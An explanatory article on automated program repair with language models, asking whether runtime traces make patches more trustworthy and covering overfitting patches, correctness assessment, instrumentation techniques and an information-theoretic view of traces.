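# Do runtime traces make code fixes written by language models more trustworthy?

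## Why is a patch that passes its tests not yet trustworthy?

Automated program repair tries to fix bugs by machine. A repair system takes a faulty program, usually with at least one test that the program fails, and produces a patch, which is a proposed change to the source code. Early systems searched through random edits or filled in templates. Most systems today use a large language model to write the patch. Some also give the model a runtime trace, a record of which lines the program executed and which values its variables took during one run. Their builders hope that patches written with a trace deserve more trust than patches written from the source code alone. Repair systems almost always check their patches by running tests.

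A test runs part of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an answer a programmer wrote down. A test suite is a project's collection of tests. In a repair task, at least one test fails because of the bug. Most of the others already pass, and engineers rerun them after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything. Tests used this way are called regression tests.

Repair then usually goes in a loop. The model writes a patch, the system applies it and runs the tests, and if something fails, the system sends the failure back to the model for another try. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop in *From Guessing to Seeing*. Their system, TraceRepair, is built around runtime traces. It scores a patch 0 if the program no longer builds, 1 if it builds but fails a test, and 2 if it passes both the originally failing test and the regression tests. TraceRepair stops at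 the first 2 and may call the model at most 40 times per bug. But a patch can score 2 without correctly fixing the bug, because the score depends only on the build and the tests.

### Three patches for February

Suppose a project has a function that returns the number of days in February. It returns 29 if the year is divisible by four (`year % 4 == 0`) and 28 otherwise. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Of the project's three tests, the function passes the ones for 2023 (28 days) and 2024 (29 days) and fails the one for 1900, returning 29 instead of 28.

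Patch A adds an exception for the year 1900. Patch B treats no century year as a leap year. Patch C uses the full calendar rule.

| Year | Right answer | Faulty code | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (tested) | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2024 (tested) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 1900 (tested) | 28 | 29 (wrong) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 2000 (untested) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 28 (wrong) | 29 |
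| 2100 (untested) | 28 | 29 (wrong) | 29 (wrong) | 28 | 28 |

All three patches pass all three tests. Patch A still has the original bug for 2100. Patch B gives a wrong answer for 2000, a year that the faulty code got right.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every test available to the repair system, and correct if it does what the program should do. A, B and C are all plausible, but only C is correct. Plausible patches that are incorrect, like A and B, are called overfitting patches. Precision is the share of plausible patches that are correct, which here is one in three. It is about the closest a single number comes to measuring trustworthiness for a developer deciding whether to accept a patch that passes its tests.

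More tests would help, but only against mistakes that somebody thought to test for. A test for 2100 rules out A but not B, and a test for 2000 rules out B but not A. No number of passed tests proves C right. A failed test can show that a patch is wrong, but a passed test doesn't show that it is right, a point *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) takes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. This is still the usual view in the field, and *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) treats final test outcomes as "incomplete evidence of repair correctness".

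### Where the worry came from

Early repair research mostly measured success by counting the patches that passed their tests. GenProg, a prominent system that used genetic search through random edits to fix C programs, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches produced the right output on the tests, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. Among the patches that did produce the right output on the tests, they found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs.

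Most of the other patches stopped the failure by removing the feature that failed. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting some code or leaving a function early. Typically only one test exercised the broken feature, so a patch that removed the feature passed. For libtiff, an image library, the patches removed a badly written overflow check, which reopened a vulnerability that could let an attacker run code on the machine.

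Qi and colleagues then wrote new tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After another round of new tests, it produced none.

In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues applied this idea to program repair in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They gave each program two independent test suites, one for building the patch and one held back for judging it. Machine-generated patches for small student programs often passed the first suite but broke behaviour that only the second checked. This happened more often when the first suite covered less of the program. The students' own fixes overfitted about as much as the machine's.

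### How a study decides that a patch is correct

Anyone can check the February function against a calendar, but real programs seldom come with a full statement of what they should do. Most studies therefore use the developer's own fix as the reference. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so researchers must rely on human readers or extra tests to compare a patch with that fix. The choice depends a good deal on the benchmark.

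*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) introduced a database of real Java bugs because testing researchers had been relying on artificial ones. The database now holds 854 reproducible bugs from open-source projects, and repair systems tested on it can normally run the failing test.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. The model sees the issue text and the old code but not the tests, and its patch has to pass both the tests that fail on the old code and the regression tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

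On Defects4J, a patch that passes the tests is considered plausible, but someone still has to judge whether it is correct. Wu and colleagues had two authors with more than five years of Java experience independently compare every plausible patch with the developer's fix. If they still disagreed after discussing a patch, they did not count it as correct. For *SiblingRepair* (2026), a system that repairs bugs needing similar edits in several places, three authors divided up 1,751 plausible patches. Most patches had one reader, but all three authors read the 222 that the first reader was unsure about.

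To test such judgments, *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2019) had 35 professional developers label 189 machine-made patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on 118 patches, and for 89% of those, their label matched the one repair researchers had published earlier. In every other case the researchers had been more lenient: they had called six wrong patches correct and left another seven undecided. This is decent agreement, but the researchers were often judging patches from their own systems, where leniency is the error one would worry about.

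Outside readers can also be wrong. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) describe a patch for a charting library that three repair systems had produced. One team had labelled it correct, another overfitting, and another unknown. Independent experts then called it overfitting, but after discussion by email, two of the original teams agreed that it was correct. Ye and colleagues also warn that the developer's fix can be imperfect. If the developer in the February example had committed patch B, a reader who compared patches strictly with that fix would have marked C as wrong.

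Extra tests can catch bad patches without relying on human readers, who may be too lenient. A test generator can run the developer's fixed program on many inputs, record the results, and check whether the machine's patch gives the same ones. Le and colleagues tried two generators on the 152 patches that most of the developers in their study had judged wrong. One exposed 27 and the other 31, for a combined total of 51. Ye and colleagues ran about 4.5 million generated tests on 638 patches and caught 274 (72%) of the 381 that human readers had labelled overfitting. They caught more partly because they compared the errors that the two programs raised as well as the values they returned. Their tests also wrongly flagged 2.3% of correct patches.

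Hidden tests written by people can reject correct patches and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that experts had already screened for faults. They chose tasks that one of the company's models, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of those have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes.

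The software that runs the tests also introduces errors. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix word for word, and if that fix lies within the code the model was asked to rewrite, the copy should pass. Nafis looked up such copies in an archive of Defects4J results. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Those records would have badly skewed a comparison of the two models.

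Perhaps one in ten human labels is open to dispute, so a lead of two or three percentage points in precision means little unless the same people judged both systems' patches under the same rules.

Some researchers don't check whether patches that pass the tests are correct. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) generated about 195,000 patches in four programming languages, far too many to read, and counted a bug as fixed if a patch passed the tests. The paper cites research suggesting that overfitting may be less of a problem than people had assumed. That may be true, but a count of patches that pass the tests cannot confirm it or measure precision.

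### What a model can work from

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DynaFix*, sort the evidence available to a repair system into three levels. In the February example they look like this:

- The source code is the function itself, with any comments and surrounding code.
- The test outcome is the news that the test for 1900 failed, with a message such as "expected 28 but got 29".
- The values inside the run are that `year` was 1900, that `year % 4` came to 0, and that the program therefore took the branch that returns 29.

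Static reasoning uses only the source code. A test result adds information from running the program, and this helps models a great deal. Campos and colleagues gave models either the faulty function alone or the function with the failing test and its error message. On 100 Java bugs, adding the test and message raised the first-attempt pass rate from 19% to 45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 15% to 49% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude reached only 28% when it was shown exactly where the code needed changing but wasn't given the test.

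The question about traces is whether the values recorded during a run add anything once the model has the failing test and the error message. We can't tell this from an experiment that compares a model given a trace with a model given only source code, since much of the gain might have come from the error message alone.

A trace of a one-line function adds very little, because anyone who knows the input and the rule can work out the values. A trace could add much more in a large program, where a wrong value may pass through dozens of functions before it makes a test fail. But a trace covers only the runs that took place. A record of every value the February function computes during its three tests would still not show what it does in 2000 or 2100, the two years that distinguish the wrong patches from the right one.

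"More trustworthy" can also mean two different things. Traces might help a system fix more bugs correctly, or they might raise precision, the share of passing patches that are correct. A system can do better on one measure without doing better on the other. Using GPT-3.5, TraceRepair produced patches that passed the tests for 264 Defects4J bugs, and 224 of those patches were correct. For RepairAgent, an earlier system in which the same model calls software tools, Wu and colleagues list 186 passing patches, of which 164 were correct. TraceRepair fixed 60 more bugs, but it also produced 40 wrong patches that passed, compared with RepairAgent's 22, and its precision was slightly lower, at 85% against 88%. The two systems differ in much besides traces, so these figures do not show what traces contributed.

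Conversely, a checker that rejects suspicious patches may raise precision without fixing any more bugs, and if it is too strict, it will reject patch C along with A and B.

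## How is a running program made to record its variable values?

A program normally keeps no record of its intermediate values. Once the February function has returned 29, the remainder it computed is gone, and the failing test shows only the wrong answer. To get a trace, someone has to add instrumentation, which is code that records values while the program runs. Each place where it records a value is called a probe. Probes can go into the source code, the compiled program, or the system that runs it. A programmer can also pause the program and look at its variables directly.

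### Print statements written by the model

The oldest method is to add print statements and run the program again. A language model can write them too, since it only has to insert a few lines into code it has already read. TraceRepair gives this job to its Probe Agent, a language model instructed to record variable values but not to fix the code.

Wu and colleagues illustrate it with Compress-26, a bug in a Java library for compressed files. A method should skip a given number of bytes in an input stream, but its test expects 10 and gets 0. The Probe Agent reads the method, the names of the failing tests and their error messages. It then picks the variables most likely to reveal the fault, typically loop counters, flags or positions in a buffer. Here it picks the number that the stream's `skip` call returns. It inserts logging code in a fixed try-catch template, so that an error in the logging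 doesn't stop the program. In simplified form, the result looks like this:

```java
while (numToSkip > 0) {
    long skipped = input.skip(numToSkip);
    try { log("skipped=" + skipped); } catch (Exception e) { }   // probe
    if (skipped == 0) {
        try { log("Action=BREAK"); } catch (Exception e) { }     // probe
        break;
    }
    numToSkip -= skipped;
}
```

The failing test then produces this log:

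```
skipped=0
Action=BREAK
```

The loop stopped on its first pass, before it reached the subtraction.

TraceRepair first compiles the project with the probes in place. If compilation fails, TraceRepair rolls the change back and the Probe Agent writes new probes. Once the code compiles, TraceRepair runs it on each failing test and keeps a separate log for each. The model chooses what to record, but the values come from the run, so the model can't make them up.

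When the system was given the exact faulty line, this worked for 631 of 673 Defects4J bugs (93.8%) with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 534 (79.3%) with GPT-3.5. When it was given only the faulty method, the rates were similar, at 92.4% and 81.1%. The Probe Agent accounted for only 5% to 7% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that TraceRepair used on each bug.

When probing fails, TraceRepair continues with an empty trace. Wu and colleagues call this falling back to static reasoning, though the later steps still run tests on each patch and use the results. With GPT-3.5, probing failed for about one bug in five, and more often in complex methods, where a trace would probably have helped most. Probing also counts as successful whenever the probes are valid code, even if they didn't record the value that mattered.

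A model asked to add print statements might also change a condition or even fix the bug, and the code could still compile. *DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checks for such changes by deleting all print statements and comments from the instrumented code and comparing the rest, line by line, with the original. Any difference means that the model changed something else. Code that passes this comparison must also compile. DebugRepair uses print statements only if a first patch, which the model writes from the code and error message alone, fails.

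The second safeguard is a fallback that needs no model. If the model's code fails the checks ten times, DebugRepair inserts print statements by rule: one after every assignment and one at every condition, loop test and return. The rules have to avoid a trap. Suppose a loop runs while `queue.remove() > 0`, where `remove` takes the next number off a queue. Printing that condition and then testing it would take two numbers off the queue on every pass instead of one. So the rules compute the condition once, store the result in a temporary variable, and use that variable for both jobs:

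```java
while (true) {
    boolean t = queue.remove() > 0;
    System.out.println("queue.remove() > 0 = " + t);
    if (!t) break;
    // the original loop body goes here
}
```

For a queue holding 5, 2 and 0, this prints:

```
queue.remove() > 0 = true
queue.remove() > 0 = true
queue.remove() > 0 = false
```

The safeguards are weaker against print statements that the model writes itself. If the model writes `System.out.println(queue.remove())`, the first check deletes that line before its comparison, so it accepts code that removes an extra number from the queue.

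Both kinds of probe seem useful. With GPT-3.5, DebugRepair correctly fixed 224 Defects4J bugs with both available, 189 with only the rules, and 181 with only the model's probes. In the last case, it had no trace whenever the model's probes failed the checks. The rules, which don't consider the particular bug, did about as well alone as the probes the model chose for each bug.

### Cutting the test down before recording

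Real tests often check several things in a row. Probes in the tested function produce output for every check, and much of it is unrelated to the failure. DebugRepair therefore slices the failing test before recording anything, keeping only the statements that can affect the failed check.

It lists the variables and objects in the failing statement and works backwards from there. It keeps any statement that assigns a listed variable. It also keeps method calls that involve a listed object, because a call such as `dataset.addValue(...)` can change `dataset` without assigning anything to it. Each statement it keeps adds its own variables to the list.

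One pass may not be enough if two names refer to the same object:

```java
List<String> listA = new ArrayList<>();
List<String> listB = listA;
listB.add("x");
assertEquals(0, listA.size());   // fails: the size is 1
```

At first the list contains only `listA`, so the first pass skips the call on `listB`. One line further up, the pass finds that `listB` is another name for `listA`, so a second pass includes the call. DebugRepair repeats this until a pass finds no new objects, then adds any helper methods and class fields that the shortened test needs.

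Slicing reduced the number of tokens in the printed output by 18.6%. Without slicing, the number of correct fixes fell from 224 to 164. Longer logs alone probably don't explain such a large drop. Slicing also shortens the test, which the model reads too.

The method follows only variables and objects, so it could drop a line such as `TimeZone.setDefault(...)` from the test, even though that line affects later results through a global setting. The shortened test might then pass, or fail for another reason.

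### Rewriting Java bytecode as the program loads

A Java compiler turns source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and the Java virtual machine runs them. In a Java version of the February function, the test `year % 4 == 0` and the line that returns 29 become:

```
iload_0      // fetch year
iconst_4     // fetch the number 4
irem         // compute the remainder
ifne L1      // if it is not zero, jump to the code that returns 28
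bipush 29
ireturn      // return 29
```

The virtual machine loads each class, a unit of Java code, when the program first needs it. A recording tool can then add instructions to the class before any of its code runs. Instructions added at `ifne`, for example, can record the value of `year` and which branch the program took.

ByteTrace, the recorder in DynaFix, puts probes where methods begin and end and at important branching instructions. The probes record the values of local variables, the branches taken, the chain of method calls and any exceptions (Java's term for runtime errors). Each entry includes its thread's ID, so that entries from different threads (strands of work that a program can run side by side) don't get mixed up. For one bug in a reader for tar archives, ByteTrace recorded that `headerBuf` held `[116, 101, 115, ..., 0, 0, ...]` at line 192, the raw bytes of a file header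 that the next call could not parse.

Huang and colleagues chose to instrument bytecode so that they could record a run without changing the source code or disrupting the program's normal flow. This suits DynaFix well, because it records a new trace after a failed patch if the patched program still compiles and runs. With print statements, the system would have to add probes to each new version and keep them out of the final patch. ByteTrace handles every version the same way and makes no model calls. But it records by fixed rules, so it can't single out the few variables that look suspicious in a particular bug.

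ByteTrace added an average of 0.95 seconds to a test run for bugs within one function and 1.85 seconds for bugs spread over several. These delays add up when a system records repeatedly. Over 388 bugs, DynaFix took a median of 7 seconds per bug to run the instrumented tests and process the traces. The mean was 172 seconds because a minority of bugs took much longer.

### Tracing Python line by line

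ByteTrace works only on the Java virtual machine. Python has a recording hook built into the interpreter, the program that runs Python code. A programmer passes a function to `sys.settrace`, and the interpreter then calls that function as the program runs. The Python documentation lists the events that trigger a call, which include entering a function, reaching a new line, returning and raising an exception. Each call comes with a frame, an object that holds the current line number and local variables. A small tracer takes only a few lines:

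```python
def february(year):          # line 1
    remainder = year % 4     # line 2
    if remainder == 0:       # line 3
        return 29            # line 4
    return 28                # line 5

import sys

def tracer(frame, event, arg):
    if event == "line":
        print(frame.f_lineno, frame.f_locals)
    elif event == "return":
        print("returned", arg)
    return tracer

sys.settrace(tracer)
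february(1900)
sys.settrace(None)
```

It prints:

```
2 {'year': 1900}
3 {'year': 1900, 'remainder': 0}
4 {'year': 1900, 'remainder': 0}
returned 29
```

The interpreter reports each line just before running it, so `remainder` first appears at line 3. Line 5 is missing because the program never reached it.

A practical tracer also needs filters. The example tracer in PyMOTW's Python tutorial *Tracing a Program As It Runs* ignores functions from other files and the `write` calls that come from its own printing. Filtering keeps the log short, but the program still runs slowly. JetBrains' *New Low Impact Monitoring API in Python 3.12* (2024) explains that even a tool that only records exceptions causes an extra function call for every line, including lines in outside packages and Python's standard library.

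*PySnooper*, a free library by Rachum, Hall and Yanokura (2019), saves programmers from writing their own tracer. They put `@pysnooper.snoop()` above a function, and the library logs each line it runs, each new or changed variable, and the value it returns. Adding `depth=2` includes the functions that it calls. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, used PySnooper to record faulty Python programs. In one of them, a search function should have returned 6 but returned nothing. Its log included these entries:

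```
New var:....... index = 0
New var:....... helper = <function ...>
Return value:.. None
```

The function had defined a helper to do the searching and then finished without calling it.

Recorded values can also be added to the source code as comments. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) collect values with `sys.settrace` and write them at the ends of the lines that produced them. Line 2 of the February function would become `remainder = year % 4  # remainder = 0`. A loop header gets the sequence of values its variable took, and a statement such as `break` gets the number of the loop iteration in which the program reached it. They do this only for assertion failures, where the program runs to the end but returns a wrong result. For crashes, they rely on the error message, which usually points close to the fault.

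### Stopping at a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a line where a debugger stops the program and waits for commands. Python's standard debugger, `pdb`, uses the same hook as the tracer above. Adnan and Kuhn call their method Breakpoint Debugging, but it doesn't pause the program.

Suppose a programmer sets a breakpoint at line 3 of the February function and calls it with 1900. The program stops just before the `if`. The command `p remainder` prints 0. The programmer can then enter `p year % 100`, which also prints 0 and shows that 1900 is a century year. The function never computes `year % 100`, so a log of its variables would not contain the result. The programmer can also step to the next line, or move up to the calling function and look at its variables.

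With a debugger, nobody has to decide in advance what to record, but each question requires a separate command. Some coding agents now issue these commands themselves. Logging suits automated repair better when a system has to process hundreds of bugs, because one run produces the whole record.

### Cutting a trace to fit a prompt

A loop can add thousands of entries to a trace, far more than a model can usefully read. Haque and colleagues recorded some traces with more than 10,000 entries. They cut prompts off at 200 lines, which shortened 5% of the trace prompts for one set of student programs and almost 10% for a set of programs submitted as answers to programming problems. They also tried using a long-input version of GPT-4 to write a shorter trace. This avoids cutting the prompt off at a fixed length, but the repair model then reads another model's summary instead of the recorded values.

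TraceRepair keeps only the last 2,000 bytes of a log, on the grounds that the most useful evidence usually comes just before the failure. When a variable takes more than six values, Adnan and Kuhn show the first four and the last two. Suppose a loop runs 200 times, logs one 40-byte entry on each pass, and records a single wrong value. TraceRepair would keep only the last 50 entries.

| Pass with the wrong value | TraceRepair: last 2,000 bytes | Breakpoint Debugging: first four and last two |
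|---|---|---|
| 3 | hidden | shown |
| 100 | hidden | hidden |
| 198 | shown | hidden |

TraceRepair's rule hides bugs that start early, such as a wrong starting value or a misread first record. If the error carries forward, as in a running total, the trace still shows wrong totals at the end, but not where they first went wrong. Breakpoint Debugging hides bugs that affect only one item in the middle of a list, or only the third item from the end.

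Both systems also limit what they record. TraceRepair stops writing to a log once it exceeds 10 MB, so that an endless loop can't fill the disk. For such a run, the last 2,000 bytes come from when the file filled up, and the end of the run is missing. Breakpoint Debugging cuts each value off after 40 characters, which would hide a missing bracket at the end of a long string. It also caps the whole trace at 6,000 characters and gives up on runs that take too long to trace, so some long computations get no trace.

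DynaFix keeps only the trace of the latest patch, which stops its prompts from growing with every attempt. It still sometimes has to shorten that trace, and Huang and colleagues say this can remove parts the model needs to connect a cause with its effect. They see this as one reason why DynaFix struggles with bugs spread over several functions, which tend to produce longer traces.

### When a trace misleads

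Some probes change the program's state, as in the queue example. Others change only its timing, which matters most when two threads share data. Suppose a bug appears only if one thread reads a total before the other has finished updating it. Printing a value takes time, and that delay may let the update finish first, so the bug doesn't appear in the recorded run. Slower runs can also cause new failures, for example when a test has a one-second time limit.

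A trace may leave out entire threads. According to the documentation for CPython, the standard Python interpreter, a function passed to `sys.settrace` covers only one thread, and programmers have to register it separately for the others. Otherwise, a shared variable can seem to change for no reason, because the thread that changed it isn't in the log.

Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has changed the code, cause a different problem. The trace comes from a new run, and if that run happens to pass, the model will be looking for a fault in the values of a successful run. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that flaky tests can leave their system without useful evidence. Their 673 bugs include only failures that they could reproduce, so the success rates for probing are weak evidence of how well it works on flaky ones. Checking that the traced run fails with the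 same message as the original would be an easy way to catch both this problem and some harmful probes, neither of which a compile check can detect.

The hardest gap to close in a trace is code that the test never runs. Adnan and Kuhn describe three steps between a fault and a failed test: the program must run the faulty line, the line must produce a wrong value, and that value must reach the result. If a test doesn't run the faulty line, its trace contains no sign of the fault. A trace also can't record missing code, such as the rule for century years that the February function lacks.

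A missing trace entry may mean that the program never reached the probe, or that the logging failed and the try-catch template hid the error. The probes may also be in the wrong place. TraceRepair records values inside the method already marked as faulty in the benchmark. In everyday use, someone has to find that method first (fault localization), and if they choose the wrong one, the trace will accurately record values from code that isn't faulty.

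## What can a trace tell a model that the code and the error message cannot?

A few recorded values led to the right fix for two real Java bugs, Compress-26 and Math-79. Researchers chose both to illustrate the benefits of their own trace-based systems, so these examples show traces at their best.

### Two bugs

In Compress-26, a test of a faulty byte-skipping method gets 0 instead of the expected 10. A model given the code and this error message, but no trace, tried to fix the subtraction in `numToSkip -= skipped`. The trace shows that the program never reached that line after `skipped=0`, so the subtraction could not have caused the failure. According to Wu and colleagues, the right fix is to fall back on reading the remaining bytes when `skip` returns 0.

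The model could have inferred this without the log. The method returns the number of bytes it has skipped, so it would not have returned 0 if the first call to `skip` had returned anything else. The test code could have helped too. Apache Commons, the project behind the library, now tests this case with a stream whose `skip` method contains only `return 0`.

The Math-79 bug is in a method that computes the distance between two points with whole-number coordinates. It squares the difference in each coordinate, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The original bug report, van Ingen's *NPE in KMeansPlusPlusClusterer unittest*, includes a test with two points whose coordinates differ by 1 and by 48,100. The squares add up to 2,313,610,001. Java's `int` type can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647, so the total wraps round to -1,981,357,295. That negative number appears in the trace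 that Huang and colleagues recorded with DynaFix. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the value is a good reason to suspect an overflow.

The error message points somewhere else. The program crashes with a null pointer exception (Java's error for using an object that isn't there) in the code that assigns points to clusters. The bad total takes several steps to get there:

1. The square root of a negative number gives a special value called "not a number", or NaN.
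2. The program looks for the nearest cluster. In Apache Commons' *KMeansPlusPlusClusterer.java*, the current version of this code, it picks a cluster only if the distance is smaller than the smallest so far. NaN always fails this comparison.
3. The version that crashed probably began with no cluster chosen. It would then have ended with none, and crashed on trying to add the point to it.

Huang and colleagues renamed the variables and rearranged the control flow in code that existing tools could already repair. They found that without the trace, a model added a null check to the distance method, which doesn't fix the overflow. The example shows that recorded values can help when variable names are unhelpful, but not that the bug is hard to find by reading ordinary code.

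Adding a null check where the program crashes would be a more dangerous mistake. The program could then skip any point it couldn't place, and van Ingen's test would probably pass, because it checks only that one cluster comes back, but the trace would still contain a negative sum of squares. *NPEFix* (Cornu, Durieux and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that can automatically skip statements that would fail on a null value while a program runs, and that treats a strategy as successful if no more errors occur.

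A trace's usefulness also depends on what it records. *Casper* (2015) presents a debugging tool that records a null's path from its source to the crash, called a causality trace. For Math-79, that trace would probably go back only as far as the search for the nearest cluster and miss the earlier overflow, which happened in a number that was never null.

### Measuring a clue in bits

Adnan and Kuhn use information theory to compare how much different kinds of feedback could reveal about a fault. They measure this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one line among four equally likely ones takes two bits, because two questions that each halve the candidates leave only one line. Finding one among 32 takes five bits.

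Take a four-line program and run it with `x = 3`:

```
a = x + 2
b = a * 2
c = b - 1
return c + 1
```

It should return 10. Suppose one line contains a mistake, each line is equally likely to be the faulty one, and we know the mistake would be `x + 1` in line 1, `a + 3` in line 2, `b - 3` in line 3 or `c + 2` in line 4.

| Faulty line | a | b | c | Returned value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
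| 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 | fail |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | fail |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 | fail |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 11 | fail |

The verdict is the same in every row, so here it gives no information about which line is faulty. A returned value of 11 shows that line 4 is faulty, but an 8 leaves three possible lines, so the returned value gives about 0.8 bits on average. The trace is different in every row, so it identifies the faulty line and gives the full 2 bits.

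Mutual information is the average number of bits by which one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Adnan and Kuhn write L for the location of the fault, y for the returned value and b for the pass-or-fail verdict. Their main result is:

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; trace)

In the example, this comes to 0 ≤ 0.8 ≤ 2. The order is always the same because each item can be worked out from the one to its right. The verdict comes from comparing the returned value with the expected one, and the returned value is the last entry in the trace. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing evidence can't add information to it.

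The three terms match three kinds of feedback. A hidden test may show only that the program failed, which is at most one bit of information. A visible test also shows the expected and actual results. A trace adds the intermediate values from the run.

### A thousand possible edits

Verdicts are especially uninformative when a system tries one unlikely fix after another. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is right. Finding it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, so ten tests would be enough if each could rule out half of the remaining edits.

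Testing a single edit does much less. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it passes, which would settle the question and give all 10 bits. Otherwise 999 edits remain, and the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.0014 bits. The average is:

0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

At that rate, a system would need about 500 tries on average to find the right edit.

But language models don't choose edits at random. Campos and colleagues found that a good model's first attempt often passes when it is given a failing test and the error message. If the edit a model rates most likely has an even chance of being right, testing it gives a full bit of information. Adnan and Kuhn accept that a model's prior knowledge can guide the search. Their example is closer to what happens after the model's most promising edits have failed and it has begun to guess.

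The calculation also assumes that only the right edit passes. In the February example, wrong patches pass too, so a pass wouldn't show whether the system had found the right one.

### Why crashes usually point closer to the fault

Testing researchers name three steps from a fault to a failed test: the faulty line runs (execution), a wrong value appears (infection), and the wrong value reaches the result (propagation).

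A crash often comes one step after the mistake that caused it. If a mistake makes an index too large, the program stops when it tries to read past the end of the list, and the error message gives the line where that read happens. The interpreter can detect this error without a description of what the program is for, because reading past the end of a list breaks a rule of the language.

When an assertion fails, the program has broken no such rule, so only the expected value in the test shows that the result is wrong. By the time the test compares the two, the wrong value has gone through all three steps. The error message gives the line in the test that made the comparison, and that line would be the same wherever the fault was in the four-line program.

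Assertion failures also make up most of the failures that remain after a model has tried to repair its programs from error messages. Adnan and Kuhn found that their share was at least 79% on each of three benchmarks.

Math-79 is an exception because it crashes far from the fault. Java doesn't treat integer overflow as an error, so the wrong total could pass from the distance method into the clustering code before the program crashed. A Java system that traced only assertion failures, as Breakpoint Debugging does in Python, would record nothing for this bug. It might be better to trace crashes too when the first fix near the reported line fails.

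The same fault can also cause a wrong answer instead of a crash. The current clustering code starts with the first cluster as its choice, so if it received a NaN distance, it would put the point in that cluster and carry on without any error. Nobody would see the mistake until they checked the clusters.

### Looking values up instead of working them out

A trace records the values a program produces as it runs, so a model can look them up instead of working them out step by step. Adnan and Kuhn illustrate the difficulty of doing this without a trace with a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. Its chance of getting 50 steps right in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

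The 98% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9% per step, the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises to 95%. But a loop can easily run for 1,000 steps, and the chance of getting all of those right is only 37%, even at 99.9% per step.

The calculation also treats every step as equally hard and every error as fatal. A model is much more likely to make a mistake when squaring 48,100 than when adding 1 to a loop counter, and some mistakes don't affect the part of the run that matters. Not every bug needs a long simulation either, since in Compress-26 the loop stops on its first pass.

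A model can also make mistakes when reading a trace. Suppose it wrongly suspects 2% of the correct values it sees. In a trace with 50 correct values, it has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. These errors are still easier to recover from than errors in simulating the code, because the next recorded value is accurate even if the model misjudges the last one, while a simulation error can make every value that depends on it wrong.

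### Information that a limited reader can use

The reader in the four-line example had the trace but didn't know which version of the program had produced it, whereas a repair model usually has the program. When an ordinary program runs on a fixed input, the code determines every value in the trace. A reader with all the code, the test and unlimited time could therefore work out the whole trace, so seeing it would add nothing. The inequality still holds for that reader, but all three of its terms are zero.

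Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) offer a way around this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, using the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can get as much from the encrypted text as from the original, but most readers can do nothing with it until someone decrypts it.

Their measure therefore depends on the reader. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is:

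I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term on the right is the reader's remaining uncertainty about Y when it predicts as well as it can without X. The second is its remaining uncertainty when it also has X. The result is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, but it can be much smaller for a more limited reader.

The code and input for Math-79 already imply that the total will be negative, but a model might not do the multiplication. The trace shows it the result. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that processing an input creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

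Some traces contain information that isn't in the prompt. A program may read the time, receive a reply over a network or call library code that the model hasn't seen. Even a model that reasoned perfectly about the prompt couldn't work out the resulting values. For most other bugs, how much a trace helps depends on how much the model would get wrong without it.

A longer trace could also be less useful. Adnan and Kuhn argue that it may distract the model from the part that matters. Language models don't reliably ignore irrelevant text in their prompts, whereas the theory of Xu and colleagues assumes that the predictor can always ignore extra information, so having it never makes the best prediction worse. The inequality limits what a trace could add, but it doesn't show that a particular model will use the trace well.

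### What the program should have done

A trace records what a program did, but finding a fault also requires some idea of what it should have done. If line 2 of the four-line program sets `b` to `a + 3` instead of twice `a`, the trace contains 5, 8, 7 and 8. None of these numbers looks wrong unless the reader knows what `b` should be.

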